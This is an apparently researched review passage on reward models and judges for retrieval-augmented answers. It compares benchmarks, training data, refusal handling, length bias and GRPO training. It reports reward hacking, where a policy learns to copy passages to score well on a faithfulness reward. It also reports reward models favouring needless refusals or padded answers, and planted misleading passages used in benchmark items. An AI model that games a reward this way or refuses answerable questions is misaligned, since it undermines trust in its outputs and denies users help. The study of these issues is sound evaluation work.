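About 500,000 questions remained. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, corrected their grammar without changing their meaning. It then labelled each one by subject, complexity, how well known the topic is and how quickly the answer goes out of date. It also flagged questions that were unclear, harmful or not seeking a fact, which the researchers removed.

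To balance the remaining questions, the researchers grouped those that shared all the same labels and had reference answers of similar length, then filled a sample of 50,000 from the smallest groups first. Simple look-ups fell from 66% of the original questions to 25% of those in the final pairs, and health questions fell from 18% to 5%. Questions about fast-changing facts rose from 2% to 14%.

Fifteen open models then answered the sampled questions from the passages. DeepSeek-V3 labelled each answer for refusal, relevance and factual support, and a fixed rule turned the labels into pairs:

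| Passages | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the answer | Addresses the question and has support | Misses the question, or addresses it without support |
| Lack the answer | Declines | Attempts an answer |

In the pump example with both passages present, this rule could pair candidate A with B, whose promise about the seals has no support. The rule has no separate test for completeness or conciseness, so it never ranks two answers that are both relevant and supported.

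The researchers also tried to stop the reward model from learning to favor particular models' styles. Each time they used a model's answer as the preferred or rejected one in a pair, they cut that model's weight by 10% in later draws for the same role. Each of the fifteen models supplied 6% to 7% of the preferred answers and 6% to 9% of the rejected ones.

This produced 5,000 pairs, with 4,000 for training, 500 for development and 500 for testing. Coman and colleagues used them to train four models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss and including the passages in the input. Training took 3 to 8 GPU-hours per model. Preparing the data took about 500 GPU-hours, more than half of them for labelling the answers.

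### What the RAGferee training runs found

Training the four models without passages reduced their accuracy on ContextualJudgeBench nearly to chance (52% to 57%), with most of the loss on pairs where declining was right. Accuracy on those pairs fell from between 66% and 83% to between 7% and 25%, but it stayed between 76% and 93% on pairs where answering was right. This is consistent with the training data, in which nine in ten pairs come from answerable questions. A model that can't check the passages is right most often on such data if it prefers the response that attempts an answer.

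In one benchmark pair, the question is what mTOR stands for, but the supplied passage is about the hormone ghrelin and never mentions mTOR. One answer is a refusal, and the other gives the correct name, mechanistic target of rapamycin. The largest RAGferee model scored the refusal higher, while its counterpart trained without passages scored the answer higher. The pair is an imperfect test, though, because the "refusal" also gives the full name while explaining what the passage lacks.

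A second set of runs varied the number of preference pairs. Models trained on 500 pairs beat most earlier scalar reward models on average, and those trained on 1,000 beat every earlier model in the comparison. Accuracy peaked at 4,000 pairs. Perhaps the base models can already compare an answer with a passage, and training mainly teaches them to use that comparison when scoring. The peak may be specific to this data, since every pair came from one dataset and one labelling procedure, so adding pairs from other sources might still help.

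Coman and colleagues also used the 4,000 pairs to train generative versions, which take both answers as input and output which is better. These scored 47% to 54%, against 70% to 75.5% for the scalar versions. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a generative model has to be right with the answers in both orders and would get only 25% by guessing. The researchers trained these versions to output only a verdict, so the result doesn't rule out that a judge that reasons first would do better.

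The labels are the weakest part of the procedure. DeepSeek-V3 classified the questions and also judged the answers, and the researchers did not compare its labels with human ones. If DeepSeek-V3 tends to accept small overstatements, the reward model will learn to accept them too, and the 500 test pairs won't reveal this flaw because they come from the same labels. The researchers also did not use their reward models to train a policy, so their evidence concerns only the ranking of existing answers.

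### RAG-Reward and its vote over four metrics

In *RAG-Reward*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) built 35,000 training pairs from three kinds of task: answering questions from web pages, describing restaurants from structured Yelp data, and summarising BBC articles. For each prompt, they picked two of twelve language models at random to write the answers.

GPT-4o compared each pair on four metrics:

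- hallucination, meaning claims that go beyond the supplied text;
- comprehensiveness;
- verbosity;
- attribution, meaning whether the answer refers to its sources, which applied only to the web questions.

The researchers weighted the metrics equally, preferred the answer that won on more of them, and discarded ties. Only three metrics applied to restaurants and news articles, so an answer that invented something could still be preferred if it won on comprehensiveness and verbosity. This seems to have been uncommon, since the preferred answers had very high win rates on hallucination. A larger gap for RAG is that none of the metrics measures refusal.

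GPT-4o kept its earlier verdict in 93.4% of 1,000 pairs when prompted to recheck it. This is weak evidence of quality because the model had access to the verdict it was checking. Human annotators agreed with its choice on 71% of 300 pairs, from 65% for restaurants to 79% for summaries.

Zhang and colleagues used these labels to train a reward model based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. It matched GPT-4o's labels on 83.8% of test pairs, compared with 78.1% for the best existing reward model. Since people matched GPT-4o only 71% of the time, the 83.8% mostly measures how well the model learned GPT-4o's preferences.

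The researchers trained a policy with RAFT, which uses best-of-N selection to choose from 16 answers per prompt and trains the policy to imitate the chosen answers. After one round, the reward model scored the new policy's answers above the old one's 71.3% of the time for a Mistral model and 66.4% for a Llama model, where 50% would mean no change. With GPT-4o as the judge, the new policy's answers won 63.1% and 66.2% of the time, respectively.

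The restaurant task is the most worrying. The reward model was most accurate there, at 88.2%, but it preferred the new policies' descriptions 66% and 69% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred them only 54% and 58% of the time. The test pairs come from twelve different models, whose outputs may be easier to tell apart than 16 attempts by one policy. GPT-4o also isn't an independent check, because the reward model was trained on its labels.

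### Legal questions with and without their source

Franzone and colleagues, in their Oxford-led study of September 2026, controlled the passages more tightly. They started from 100 expert-written questions about Victorian criminal law, each with a reference answer and one supporting passage from a judges' guide of 4,876 passages. They call their dataset LegalRewardBench, but a different benchmark by Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) has the same name and contains 1,331 human-checked Chinese legal pairs without retrieved passages. Every figure below concerns the Victorian dataset.

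For an answerable set, Franzone and colleagues mixed the supporting passage with nine distractors. For an unanswerable set, they removed that passage and used ten distractors. They also excluded every passage from the same part of the guide as the supporting one, in case a neighbouring section contained the answer. They chose distractors in three ways (at random, by shared keywords and by similar meaning), so each question has three answerable sets and three unanswerable ones.

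The four answer-writing models correctly declined to answer 95% of the time when the distractors were random passages, but only about 74% of the time when the distractors resembled the question in wording or meaning. This supports discarding easy unanswerable cases, as RAGferee does.

The four models wrote 2,400 answers. GPT-OSS-120B first labelled each one as an attempt, a refusal or unusable text, then labelled the attempts for faithfulness, correctness and completeness. An answer that admits a gap but still reaches a conclusion counts as an attempt. The ranking rule depends on the passages:

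- If they contain the answer, an attempt beats a refusal. Between two attempts, faithfulness decides, then correctness against the reference answer, then completeness.
- If they don't, a refusal beats an attempt and nothing else counts.

Of 3,600 possible comparisons, 1,220 produced a winner. Most of them set an answer against a refusal:

| What decided the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Answering was right, refusing was wrong | 610 |
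| Refusing was right, answering was wrong | 347 |
| Faithfulness | 169 |
| Correctness | 56 |
| Completeness | 38 |

Three more language models then labelled the same answers. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs from the new labels, the preferred answer stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and switched in 1.2%. Most of the rest presumably became ties. Agreement was nearly perfect on whether an answer was a refusal and clearly weaker on faithfulness. This relabelling is a better check than RAGferee had, although no legal expert reviewed the labels.

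### How length distorts log-probability scores

Franzone and colleagues trained language models on these pairs with DPO and used the probability of an answer as its score. This creates a problem, because their refusals averaged 11 or 12 tokens and the competing answers about 94 to 104. Suppose a model assigns the following log-probabilities to a refusal and an answer:

| | Tokens | Average per token | Sum |
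|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 12 | −1.0 | −12 |
| Answer | 80 | −0.5 | −40 |

The refusal's sum is 28 higher than the answer's, even though the answer's words are more predictable on average. The per-token average reverses the order, with −0.5 for the answer and −1.0 for the refusal. The answer's average would have to rise to −0.15 for its sum to match the refusal's.

*REFA* (2024) points out that when two answers have the same average log-probability per token, the shorter one has the higher sum. On the 957 legal pairs that set an answer against a refusal, a model that always chose the refusal would get 347 right, or 36%. It would score very well on unanswerable questions and very poorly on answerable ones, without using any passage.

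*SimPO* (2024) proposes the average as a training reward because, with the sum, training has to raise the probability of a long preferred answer artificially before it can outscore a short one. The average is also biased, because predictable words raise it. If the 80-token answer adds 40 tokens copied from a passage, at −0.1 each, its average improves from −0.50 to −0.37. A reward model that scores this way could favour pump candidate D, which copies the warranty passage word for word.

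DPO has a related problem during training, although it measures each answer against the starting model. If every token's log probability rises by 0.1, an 80-token answer gains 8 and a 12-token refusal gains 1.2. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report for a small language model, describes a version of DPO that divides by length, so both would gain 0.1.

Franzone and colleagues kept ordinary DPO for training. They scored ContextualJudgeBench with the sum, as earlier work had, and their own legal pairs with the average. Neither score includes the starting model, so neither is quite the quantity DPO trains. *SimPO* points out that a model can rank a pair correctly by DPO's reward and still give the preferred answer a lower average probability than the rejected one.

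### Rewriting the pairs to balance their length

Changing the score doesn't remove the length difference from the training data, so Franzone and colleagues also used Ministral-8B, a small open model, to rewrite the shorter response in many pairs. It expanded correct refusals to two or three sentences, replaced wrong refusals with confident answers from general knowledge, and replaced bare replies such as "No" with brief but incomplete answers.

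The results for Ministral-8B, which they then trained, look impressive:

| Training pairs | Accuracy on legal pairs | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | |
| ContextualJudgeBench | 67.6% | 8.3 |
| Legal, original | 61.9% | 2.6 |
| Both, original | 66.0% | 6.7 |
| Legal, rewritten | 81.8% | 22.5 |
| ContextualJudgeBench and rewritten legal | 84.9% | 25.6 |

Gemma 2-2B, a smaller model from another family, gained 19.6 points from the last combination. Ministral gained 35.3 points on the legal test pairs with DPO, which compares preferred and rejected answers, but only 1.9 when the researchers trained it on the preferred answers alone.

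However, they rewrote the test pairs too. The 84.9% comes from 156 test pairs and 124 validation pairs, and the study's record of computing time lists rewriting for the training and test pairs but not for the validation pairs. Accuracy on the test pairs, which had the same rewriting as the training data, rose about 35 points, from 56.4% to 91.7%. If both sets of figures use the same scoring, accuracy on the validation pairs, which did not have that rewriting, must have risen only about 14 points, from about 63% to 77%.

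The 14 points are probably the better estimate of what the model would gain on natural answers, but a rough one. The researchers split the data by question, so each of the two sets covers only about ten questions. Pairs about the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be with 124 independent pairs.

Rewriting also changed what a reward model can learn from the pairs. An original pair might contrast a correct answer with a needless refusal. After rewriting, it contrasts the correct answer with one from general knowledge, so it tests faithfulness instead of over-refusal. Because a refusal is never the worse answer in the rewritten pairs, a model that learned to prefer every refusal would not be penalized on them, although it would rank candidate C first even when the pump's warranty is in the passages.

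The rewriter didn't see the passages either, so its longer refusals explain why the passages are insufficient without any knowledge of what they contain, and some of its "wrong" answers may happen to be right. A model that recognised the rewriter's style could also learn to reject its answers and accept its refusals. Before rewriting, 138 of the 156 test pairs contrasted an answer with a refusal, so this shortcut, with guesses on the other 18 pairs, would score about 94%. The reward model could therefore have reached its actual 91.7% without checking the passages, though the score doesn't prove that it did. Scoring the same pairs with the passages removed would help to show whether it used the shortcut.

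On ContextualJudgeBench, whose test pairs the researchers did not change, training on the combined data raised Ministral's accuracy from 30% to 78% where refusing was right and from 74% to 93% where answering was right. The model had therefore not simply learned to prefer refusals, probably because the general training pairs include needless refusals. Rewriting the legal pairs did not improve results on this benchmark. Overall accuracy was 73.7% with the original legal pairs in the training data and averaged 72.0% over three runs with the rewritten ones.

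The trained Ministral remained weak on completeness, getting 50% of the pairs right for question answering and 45% for summaries. Franzone and colleagues blame the legal data, which have 25 times as many refusal pairs as completeness pairs. Summed scoring may also contribute, since the model often chose the shorter, less complete answer.

### Uneven transfer to US law

The researchers also tested the trained models on two sets of US legal questions. One has 500 yes-or-no questions about state housing law, each with the relevant statute. The other has 117 multiple-choice questions from the bar exam, each with a passage of case law. In both, the model must score the correct answer above a wrong one.

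| Model | Housing law, before and after | Bar exam, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 54.2% → 70.4% | 56.4% → 60.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.8% → 55.4% | 54.7% → 54.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50.8% → 53.0% | 60.7% → 61.5% |

Only Ministral's gain on housing law is large. Before training, it preferred "Yes" as the answer to almost every question, so it was right on all the questions whose answer was yes and on 0.3% of those whose answer was no. After training, it was right on 60.7% of the yes questions and 74.2% of the no questions, so it had begun to distinguish between them. Its gain on the bar exam was five more questions out of 117, which could easily be chance.

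Franzone and colleagues suggest that checking a conclusion against a supplied text transfers more easily than legal reasoning does. Ministral's results on the housing questions fit this explanation, because the statute is in the prompt and the answer is a plain yes or no. But the two Qwen models barely improved with the same statutes, so the benefit seems to depend also on the base model. Neither US test includes a case where the model should prefer a refusal, so the results don't show whether the training on refusals carries over to another country's law.

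## How well reward models judge RAG answers

Two benchmarks test whether a reward model can pick the better of two RAG answers, and they rank models differently. The RAGferee models lead on ContextualJudgeBench but trail ordinary reward models on RAG-RewardBench. Much of the difference comes from how each benchmark defines the better answer.

### The pairs in ContextualJudgeBench

Xu and colleagues divided their 2,000 pairs almost equally into eight parts. Refusal has two parts, one where the passages contain the answer and one where they don't. Faithfulness, completeness and conciseness each have one part for questions and one for summaries. Each part tests one step of the strict order, so the two answers in a pair are supposed to tie on every earlier step.

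For summaries, the researchers reused ratings that people had given in earlier studies. For questions, they combined such ratings with answers from language models:

| Part | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, answerable | Existing answer | Refusal by a language model |
| Refusal, unanswerable | Refusal by a language model | Answer by a language model that had to give one |
| Faithfulness | Existing answer, or one that people rated as faithful | Answer that strays from the passages, or one that people rated as less faithful |
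| Completeness | Existing answer, or one with nothing missing | Answer with details removed, or one that people marked as missing information |
| Conciseness | Existing answer, or one without padding | Answer with added quotations, or one that people marked as redundant or irrelevant |

The instructions for writing unfaithful answers allowed those answers to be correct. A reward model can therefore lose points if it scores true answers above answers supported by the retrieved documents.

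The refusals are more persuasive than "I don't know" because the prompt asked the model to name specific missing information, even when the passages answered the question. In one pair, the passages give the keyboard shortcuts for a line break in Excel on a Mac, but the refusal cites missing information about different versions of macOS. In an unanswerable pair, the question is how far the largest lake in New Hampshire lies below Lake Kanasatka. The passages describe both lakes but don't give their elevations. The worse answer mentions this, then gives a figure of six feet based on "typical elevations".

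Because the same prompt produced the refusals in both parts, a judge can't score well overall by rewarding or penalizing their style. A judge that always picked the refusal would score 100% on one part and 0% on the other.

### The first results

In early 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 11 models trained as judges and nine general-purpose models. They report consistent accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right with the two answers in either order, so random guessing gets 25%. They also ran RAGAS and a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, which score each answer separately.

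| Part | o1 | SFRJudge-70B | RAGAS | MiniCheck-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, answerable | 96.0% | 87.6% | 62.4% | 93.6% |
| Refusal, unanswerable | 48.4% | 32.4% | 60.0% | 20.4% |
| Faithfulness, questions | 84.4% | 60.8% | 78.8% | 83.2% |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 59.2% | 54.8% | 54.4% | 70.4% |
| Completeness, questions | 48.4% | 40.8% | 22.4% | – |
| Completeness, summaries | 63.7% | 53.4% | 23.1% | – |
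| Conciseness, questions | 15.3% | 44.7% | – | – |
| Conciseness, summaries | 27.0% | 36.1% | – | – |
| Average | 55.3% | 51.4% | – | – |

OpenAI's o1 did best overall, and SFRJudge-70B was the best of the trained judges. Both were far better at rejecting a needless refusal than at accepting a justified one. Judge training seems to cause some of this gap. SFRJudge-70B started from Llama-3.1-70B, which scored 48.0% on justified refusals and 59.6% on needless ones. After judge training, the scores were 32.4% and 87.6%. Xu and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few justified refusals, so the judge learned to prefer responses that attempt an answer.

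MiniCheck has the same weakness for a different reason. It scored the justified refusal higher in only 20.4% of pairs, probably because no passage supports a statement about what the passages lack. It was competitive with o1 on faithfulness and, taking the figures at face value, clearly ahead on summaries. RAGAS was more balanced on refusals but did poorly on completeness. It could judge a completeness pair correctly only if it first rated both answers equally faithful, and those ratings must often differ because faithfulness is scored as a fraction.

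On conciseness for questions, o1's 15.3% is worse than guessing, so it must have favoured the padded answers. It could tell which answer was more concise, though. When given only the criterion that each part tests, instead of the full order of criteria, o1 rose to 64.3% on this part and from 55.3% to 63.1% overall. Nearly all of the overall gain came from the two conciseness parts. Perhaps o1 had counted the extra quotations as completeness, which ranks above conciseness in the full order.

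Naming the criterion didn't help o1 with justified refusals, where its accuracy was 47.2%. It made Llama-3.1-8B choose refusals almost regardless of the passages, so its accuracy rose from 43.2% to 93.6% on justified refusals but fell from 28.0% to zero on needless refusals.

A judge can also reach a correct verdict by applying the wrong criterion. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations that six judges gave for their correct verdicts. Accuracy fell by about 20 points on average when only verdicts based on the intended criterion counted as correct. The judges mostly had the right reasons on refusal and faithfulness, but often not on completeness and conciseness. GPT-4o may have misread some explanations, although checking a stated reason is easier than judging the answers.

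### Juries, repeated sampling and length

Juries of three judges, deciding by majority vote, rarely beat their best member, whether the judges had 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. Majority voting works when the members are mostly right and make different mistakes, but these judges hardly agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement, they barely exceeded 0.2 even on the part of the test where they agreed most.

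Asking one judge ten times and taking the majority verdict also made little difference. Repetition averages out random variation, but it can't remove a consistent preference for long answers or for whichever answer comes second. Prompting judges to assess the faithfulness of each answer before comparing them had little effect either.

Accuracy generally fell as the passages got longer, though SFRJudge-70B's held steady. Answer length mattered more. With over 1,000 tokens of passages, six strong judges averaged 64% on the shortest answers and 21% on answers longer than 256 tokens. With the shortest passages, they averaged 57% and 58%, respectively.

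Part of this pattern probably reflects the mix of pairs. Judges did worst on the conciseness pairs for questions, which also have the longest answers, averaging 199 tokens compared with about 100 in the other parts. Many of the errors on long answers may therefore be errors in judging padding. A fair test would lengthen the passages while keeping the question and both answers the same.

These scores come from old models. A brief search in December 2026 found no ContextualJudgeBench scores for that year's leading models. Franzone and colleagues used the benchmark in September 2026, but the models they trained were small open ones.

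### Two scales in one table

Scalar reward models score each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect them and random guessing gets 50%. Coman and colleagues list these models in the same table as judges that had to be right in both orders. They give the chance level for each type but put the averages in one column, where o1's 55.3% looks worse than the 59.7% of the best general-purpose scalar model, a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model.

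A fairer comparison uses a judge's average accuracy over the two orders. Xu and colleagues also report "optimistic" accuracy, the share of pairs that a judge gets right in at least one order. If $C$ is consistent accuracy, $O$ is optimistic accuracy, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the accuracies in the two orders, then

$$\frac{A_1 + A_2}{2} = \frac{C + O}{2}$$

This holds because a pair the judge gets right in both orders counts twice on each side, and a pair it gets right in only one order counts once. For o1, $C$ is 55.3% and $O$ is 68.3%, so its average accuracy is 61.8%, slightly higher than the Skywork model's.

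When the order of the two answers was swapped, o1 changed its verdict on 13.0% of pairs. It was wrong in both orders on 31.7%. Xu and colleagues conclude that judges are inconsistent rather than consistently wrong, but o1, their best judge, was consistently wrong more often than it was inconsistent.

OffsetBias, an 8-billion-parameter judge, performed close to guessing, with an average accuracy of about 53%. Its consistent accuracy was 32.6% and its optimistic accuracy was 73.1%. A coin flip would get 75% on optimistic accuracy because it has two chances to be right, so the 73.1% gives little support to their suggestion that judge training may raise the ceiling on performance.

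The published figures aren't enough to do this conversion for each part, but they do set limits because optimistic accuracy can't exceed 100%. For example, o1's average accuracy on justified refusals must be between 48.4% and 74.2%.

The untrained models in the legal study by Franzone and colleagues were close to chance on US housing law because they were scored in a third way. The study used the probability each model assigned to the words of an answer, rather than asking it which answer was better. A model can assign high probability to a wrong answer and still reject it when asked to judge, so these baselines are weak evidence of how well the same models would do as judges.

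Jin and colleagues' results suggest how much the scoring method can matter. On their benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model got 55.1% when they scored answers by probability. The scalar reward model of the same family and size got 65.3%, although it had also had training of its own.

### What training on RAG pairs adds

The RAGferee models are scalar, so their scores are on the 50% scale. The largest, with 24 billion parameters, got 75.2% on ContextualJudgeBench, 15.5 points above the best general-purpose scalar model. It beat o1's converted score by 13.4 points, less than the 19.9-point gap in the published table. Xu and colleagues' single-criterion prompt could narrow the gap further, since o1's average accuracy with it must be at least 63.1%.

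| Part | Skywork 8B | Skywork 27B | Four RAGferee models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, answerable | 92.8% | 88.8% | 92.0–92.8% |
| Refusal, unanswerable | 8.0% | 23.2% | 66.4–82.8% |
| Faithfulness, questions | 72.8% | 76.8% | 82.8–87.2% |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 62.8% | 61.2% | 66.8–75.6% |
| Completeness, questions | 64.4% | 64.4% | 57.6–65.6% |
| Completeness, summaries | 72.9% | 69.7% | 62.9–66.9% |
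| Conciseness, questions | 52.5% | 43.5% | 71.4–86.3% |
| Conciseness, summaries | 48.4% | 49.6% | 52.0–57.0% |

The largest gain is on justified refusals. The smaller Skywork model scored 8% on pairs where guessing gets 50%, so it chose the unsupported answer 92% of the time. The RAGferee models corrected this without becoming worse at rejecting needless refusals. The two best, at 81.6% and 82.8%, also beat o1 on this part, whatever o1's exact average accuracy was.

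Completeness did not improve, and on summaries all four RAGferee models scored lower than both Skywork models. This fits their training data, which contain no pairs in which both answers are relevant and supported. On faithfulness, MiniCheck's scores of 83.2% and 70.4% are within the range of the RAGferee models' scores, so a developer who only needs to check faithfulness may not need a RAG reward model.

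On the 500 test pairs built with their own procedure, Coman and colleagues report accuracy of 77.4% to 83.4% for the RAGferee models and 46.6% to 57.0% for the general ones. Two of the pairs they print show why this test deserves less weight. In one, the question is how Oprah Winfrey built schools, and the preferred answer copies three passages about her academy's graduates verbatim, much like pump candidate D, but doesn't answer the question. In the other, the preferred answer opens with the model's rambling working notes, and the rejected one clearly explains how the body takes in air. The 14-billion-parameter RAGferee model agreed with the label both times.

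### RAG-RewardBench

Jin and colleagues built their 1,485 pairs of answers from questions in existing datasets. They retrieved documents with six search methods, including Google Search, and had 24 language models answer the questions. Four commercial models then graded every answer on a five-point scale for qualities such as correctness, faithfulness and logical consistency. The researchers dropped questions on which the graders disagreed too much, averaged the remaining grades, and paired answers whose average grades differed by between one and two points.

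The pairs fall into six parts: general helpfulness, reasoning over several documents, citation, harmlessness, abstention, and conflict between documents. To check the labels, a graduate-level annotator judged 50 pairs from each part. These judgments had an average correlation of 0.84 with the benchmark's labels, ranging from 0.74 for reasoning to 0.92 for harmlessness. This suggests that the graders applied their criteria sensibly, but it doesn't show whether those criteria suit a contextual reward model.

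Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B did best of the 45 reward models tested, with an accuracy of 78.3%. This score is averaged over both orders of the two answers, so guessing gets 50%. Citation was among the hardest parts, and the same model got 68.1% on it. On ContextualJudgeBench, the model had a consistent accuracy of 39.6%, which counts only the pairs it judged correctly in both orders. Its average accuracy there can't be above 69.8%, so the different scales explain only part of the gap between the two scores.

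Jin and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict how well a reward model picks answers. They took 200 questions from each of two datasets that require combining several facts, had two Llama models write 32 answers to each question, and used seven reward models to pick the best. Reward models that scored higher on the reasoning part of the benchmark tended to pick better answers, with an average correlation of 0.80. Answers were scored by how much of the reference answer they contained, which doesn't penalise long answers. The result therefore shows that the benchmark predicts correctness, but it doesn't show whether the benchmark predicts how well the passages support an answer.

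### Removing the passages

On RAG-RewardBench, the RAGferee models scored between 59.2% and 63.1%, while four general-purpose scalar models scored between 67.3% and 74.1%. Coman and colleagues had expected the reverse, so they retested the models on the same pairs with the passages removed. The general-purpose models lost only 3.2 to 4.5 points, while the RAGferee models gained 2.8 to 7.9 points.

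They conclude that RAG-RewardBench may mostly measure general preferences about answers, and that its passages may often be irrelevant or unhelpful. They argue that if the passages were essential, removing them should have brought every model close to 50%.

There is another possible explanation. The labels may depend on the passages but sometimes favour the answer that departs from them, because it is true or harmless. The appendix gives results for each part, which make it possible to test this. The table shows accuracy with the passages and then without them:

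| Part | Pairs | Skywork 27B | RAGferee 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 262 | 76.0% → 66.8% | 67.6% → 63.7% |
| Reasoning | 306 | 73.2% → 64.4% | 67.0% → 62.1% |
| Citation | 361 | 64.8% → 59.3% | 58.7% → 61.5% |
| Harmlessness | 155 | 79.4% → 93.5% | 47.7% → 81.3% |
| Abstention | 217 | 80.6% → 75.6% | 71.9% → 80.2% |
| Conflict | 184 | 78.8% → 78.3% | 48.4% → 70.1% |
| All | 1,485 | 74.1% → 70.0% | 61.5% → 67.9% |

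In the harmlessness and conflict parts, the better answer may have to go against a passage. Weighted by their number of pairs, these two parts account for about 6.2 points of the 24-billion-parameter model's 6.4-point gain, while gains and losses on the other four nearly cancel out. For the other three RAGferee models, the two parts add more than the total gain because the other four, taken together, reduce it.

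This is what one would expect from a reward model that favours answers supported by the passages. A planted document in the prompt supports the false answer, and all four RAGferee models scored below 50% on conflict. Removing the document removes that support. Similarly, a leaked phone number is a well-supported claim as long as the customer record is present.

The abstention part has a different flaw: all of its questions come with insufficient passages, so refusing is always right, even with no passages at all. A model that can detect missing passages should score higher without them, as all four RAGferee models did. ContextualJudgeBench avoids this problem by including needless refusals to answerable questions.

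The small overall loss for the general models is also misleading, because gains on harmlessness partly offset losses elsewhere. Without the passages, these models lost 9 to 12 points on helpfulness and 6 to 12 on reasoning, but gained 10 to 27 on harmlessness. Excluding the harmlessness pairs, Skywork 27B's loss grows from about 4 points to about 6. The passages therefore carry information in the parts where the supported answer is usually also the good one.

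Coman and colleagues are still partly right. Even without passages, the general models got between 59% and 70% on helpfulness and reasoning, so a model can judge a fair amount from an answer's style or its agreement with common knowledge. The clearest case is citations, where two RAGferee models scored about 65% without the passages, higher than with them, even though checking a citation requires its source. The graders had marked clarity and how fine-grained the citations were, as well as whether they were correct, and a model can judge some of that from the answer alone.

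Coman and colleagues print a pair of answers that shows the preference for truth. The question is who wrote the screenplay for the film *Up*. No passage gives the answer, although one mentions a screenwriter who illustrated a related children's book. The preferred answer correctly names Bob Peterson and Pete Docter but cites a passage that doesn't mention them. The rejected answer reports what the passage contains and states that no other reference names the screenwriter. A contextual reward model should prefer the rejected answer, and the 14-billion-parameter RAGferee model did.

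The same RAGferee model's choice in another printed pair is harder to defend on either view. Four planted passages name Quentin Tarantino as director of the 2005 film *Man of the House*, and a genuine one names Stephen Herek. The preferred answer names Herek but credits an earlier film of the same title to a Paul Day, whom no passage mentions. The rejected answer credits Tarantino with both films. The model chose the rejected answer, which is wrong about the 2005 film and unsupported about the earlier one.

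The different definitions of a good answer don't explain all of the RAGferee models' poor results. With the passages present, the 24-billion-parameter model trailed Skywork 27B by 8 points on helpfulness, 6 on reasoning and 9 on abstention, where following the passages should have helped. Its 4,000 training pairs came from short web passages and a single labelling procedure, so it may have learned less about other kinds of answer. Its lead on ContextualJudgeBench may not extend to every RAG system.

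The passage-removal results also come from a different kind of test than the near-chance results on ContextualJudgeBench. For ContextualJudgeBench, Coman and colleagues trained new models without passages. For RAG-RewardBench, they took models trained with passages and removed the passages at scoring time, giving the models a kind of input they had never learned to handle. Running the same removal on both benchmarks would allow a cleaner comparison.

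### Long inputs

The results on RAG-RewardBench show that scalar models can make some use of passages with a few thousand tokens. In the benchmark's helpfulness part, average prompt length ranges from about 760 to 6,400 tokens depending on the dataset, and removing the passages lowered every general model's score by at least 9 points. This is more encouraging than the study by Tang and colleagues, in which four generative judges fell below 50% at 4,000 tokens.

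Long-RewardBench has inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The researchers took questions with long source texts from existing datasets, had several models answer, and ranked the answers with automatic measures such as word overlap with a reference. For the length test, they used 150 pairs at each of seven lengths. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B was right on almost every document question when the text was under 1,000 tokens. Larger size did little to prevent errors on longer texts, where Qwen3-8B did nearly as well as models with 70 billion parameters.

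Tang and colleagues examined which parts of the input the models attended to and found that the models failed to connect the answers with the relevant parts of the text. But this can't be the only cause of the low scores, because a judge that ignored the text and guessed would still get about 50%. Llama-3.3-70B got 0% on one kind of task at 128,000 tokens, and OffsetBias got 3.0% on questions about long documents. The researchers also found that some judges didn't follow the required output format or wrote explanations that contradicted their verdicts. OffsetBias also has a maximum input of only 8,000 tokens, according to Xu and colleagues. Some of the lowest scores therefore probably reflect unusable verdicts, which a scalar reward model can't produce.

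Tang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem through training. They picked out the parts of a long text that mattered for a comparison, had a strong model judge the answers from those parts alone, and then paired its verdict with the full text to make a training example. A second stage of training rewarded explanations that matched their verdicts.

The training raised Llama-3.1-8B from 27.0% to 40.5% on the full benchmark, which includes rankings of up to four answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same, at 40.9%, and random choices would get 37.5%. On pairs about long documents, where guessing gets 50%, the trained model rose from 43.0% to 54.6%, while Gemini got 65.4%. The training seems to have done more to fix unusable verdicts than to teach the model to compare an answer with a long text.

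The way they made the training examples suggests a simpler remedy, giving the reward model only the passages that bear on the answer. But if the selection kept only the passages an answer cites, pump candidate B could cite the older model's manual for its promise about the seals, and the reward model might never see the passage about the right pump.

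## Training a model on a faithfulness reward

The benchmarks so far test reward models on existing answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy shifts towards whatever scores well, so a slight bias in the reward can grow into a large change in behaviour. When the reward is the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support, the policy can learn to copy the passages instead of writing more reliable sentences.

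### How GRPO works

Much of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps for each question:

1. The policy writes several answers, often eight.
2. A reward model or checker scores each one.
3. The algorithm standardises the scores by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. It makes the text of above-average answers more likely and the text of below-average answers less likely.

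The standardised score is the answer's advantage. For answer $i$ with reward $R_i$,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. GRPO uses the group's average as the expected score, whereas PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second trained model to estimate it. The usual penalty for drift from the starting model is the KL penalty.

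Suppose a group is the four pump answers, with both passages in the prompt. The reward is the share of sentences that a checker accepts, and the checker rejects remarks about missing information, as RAGAS did. Candidate D, the copied passage, scores 1. A and B score 0.5 each, and C, the refusal, scores 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the advantages are +1.41 for D, 0 for A and B, and −1.41 for C. The update makes the copied passage more likely. A and B contribute nothing to the update, although A is the best answer and B contains an invented promise about the seals.

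### Why the reward favours copying

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show that this preference follows from how the reward is built. Let $s_c$ be the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, $s_a$ the share of self-written sentences that it accepts, and ρ the share of the answer's sentences that are copies. The reward is the average of the two acceptance rates, weighted by how many sentences of each kind there are:

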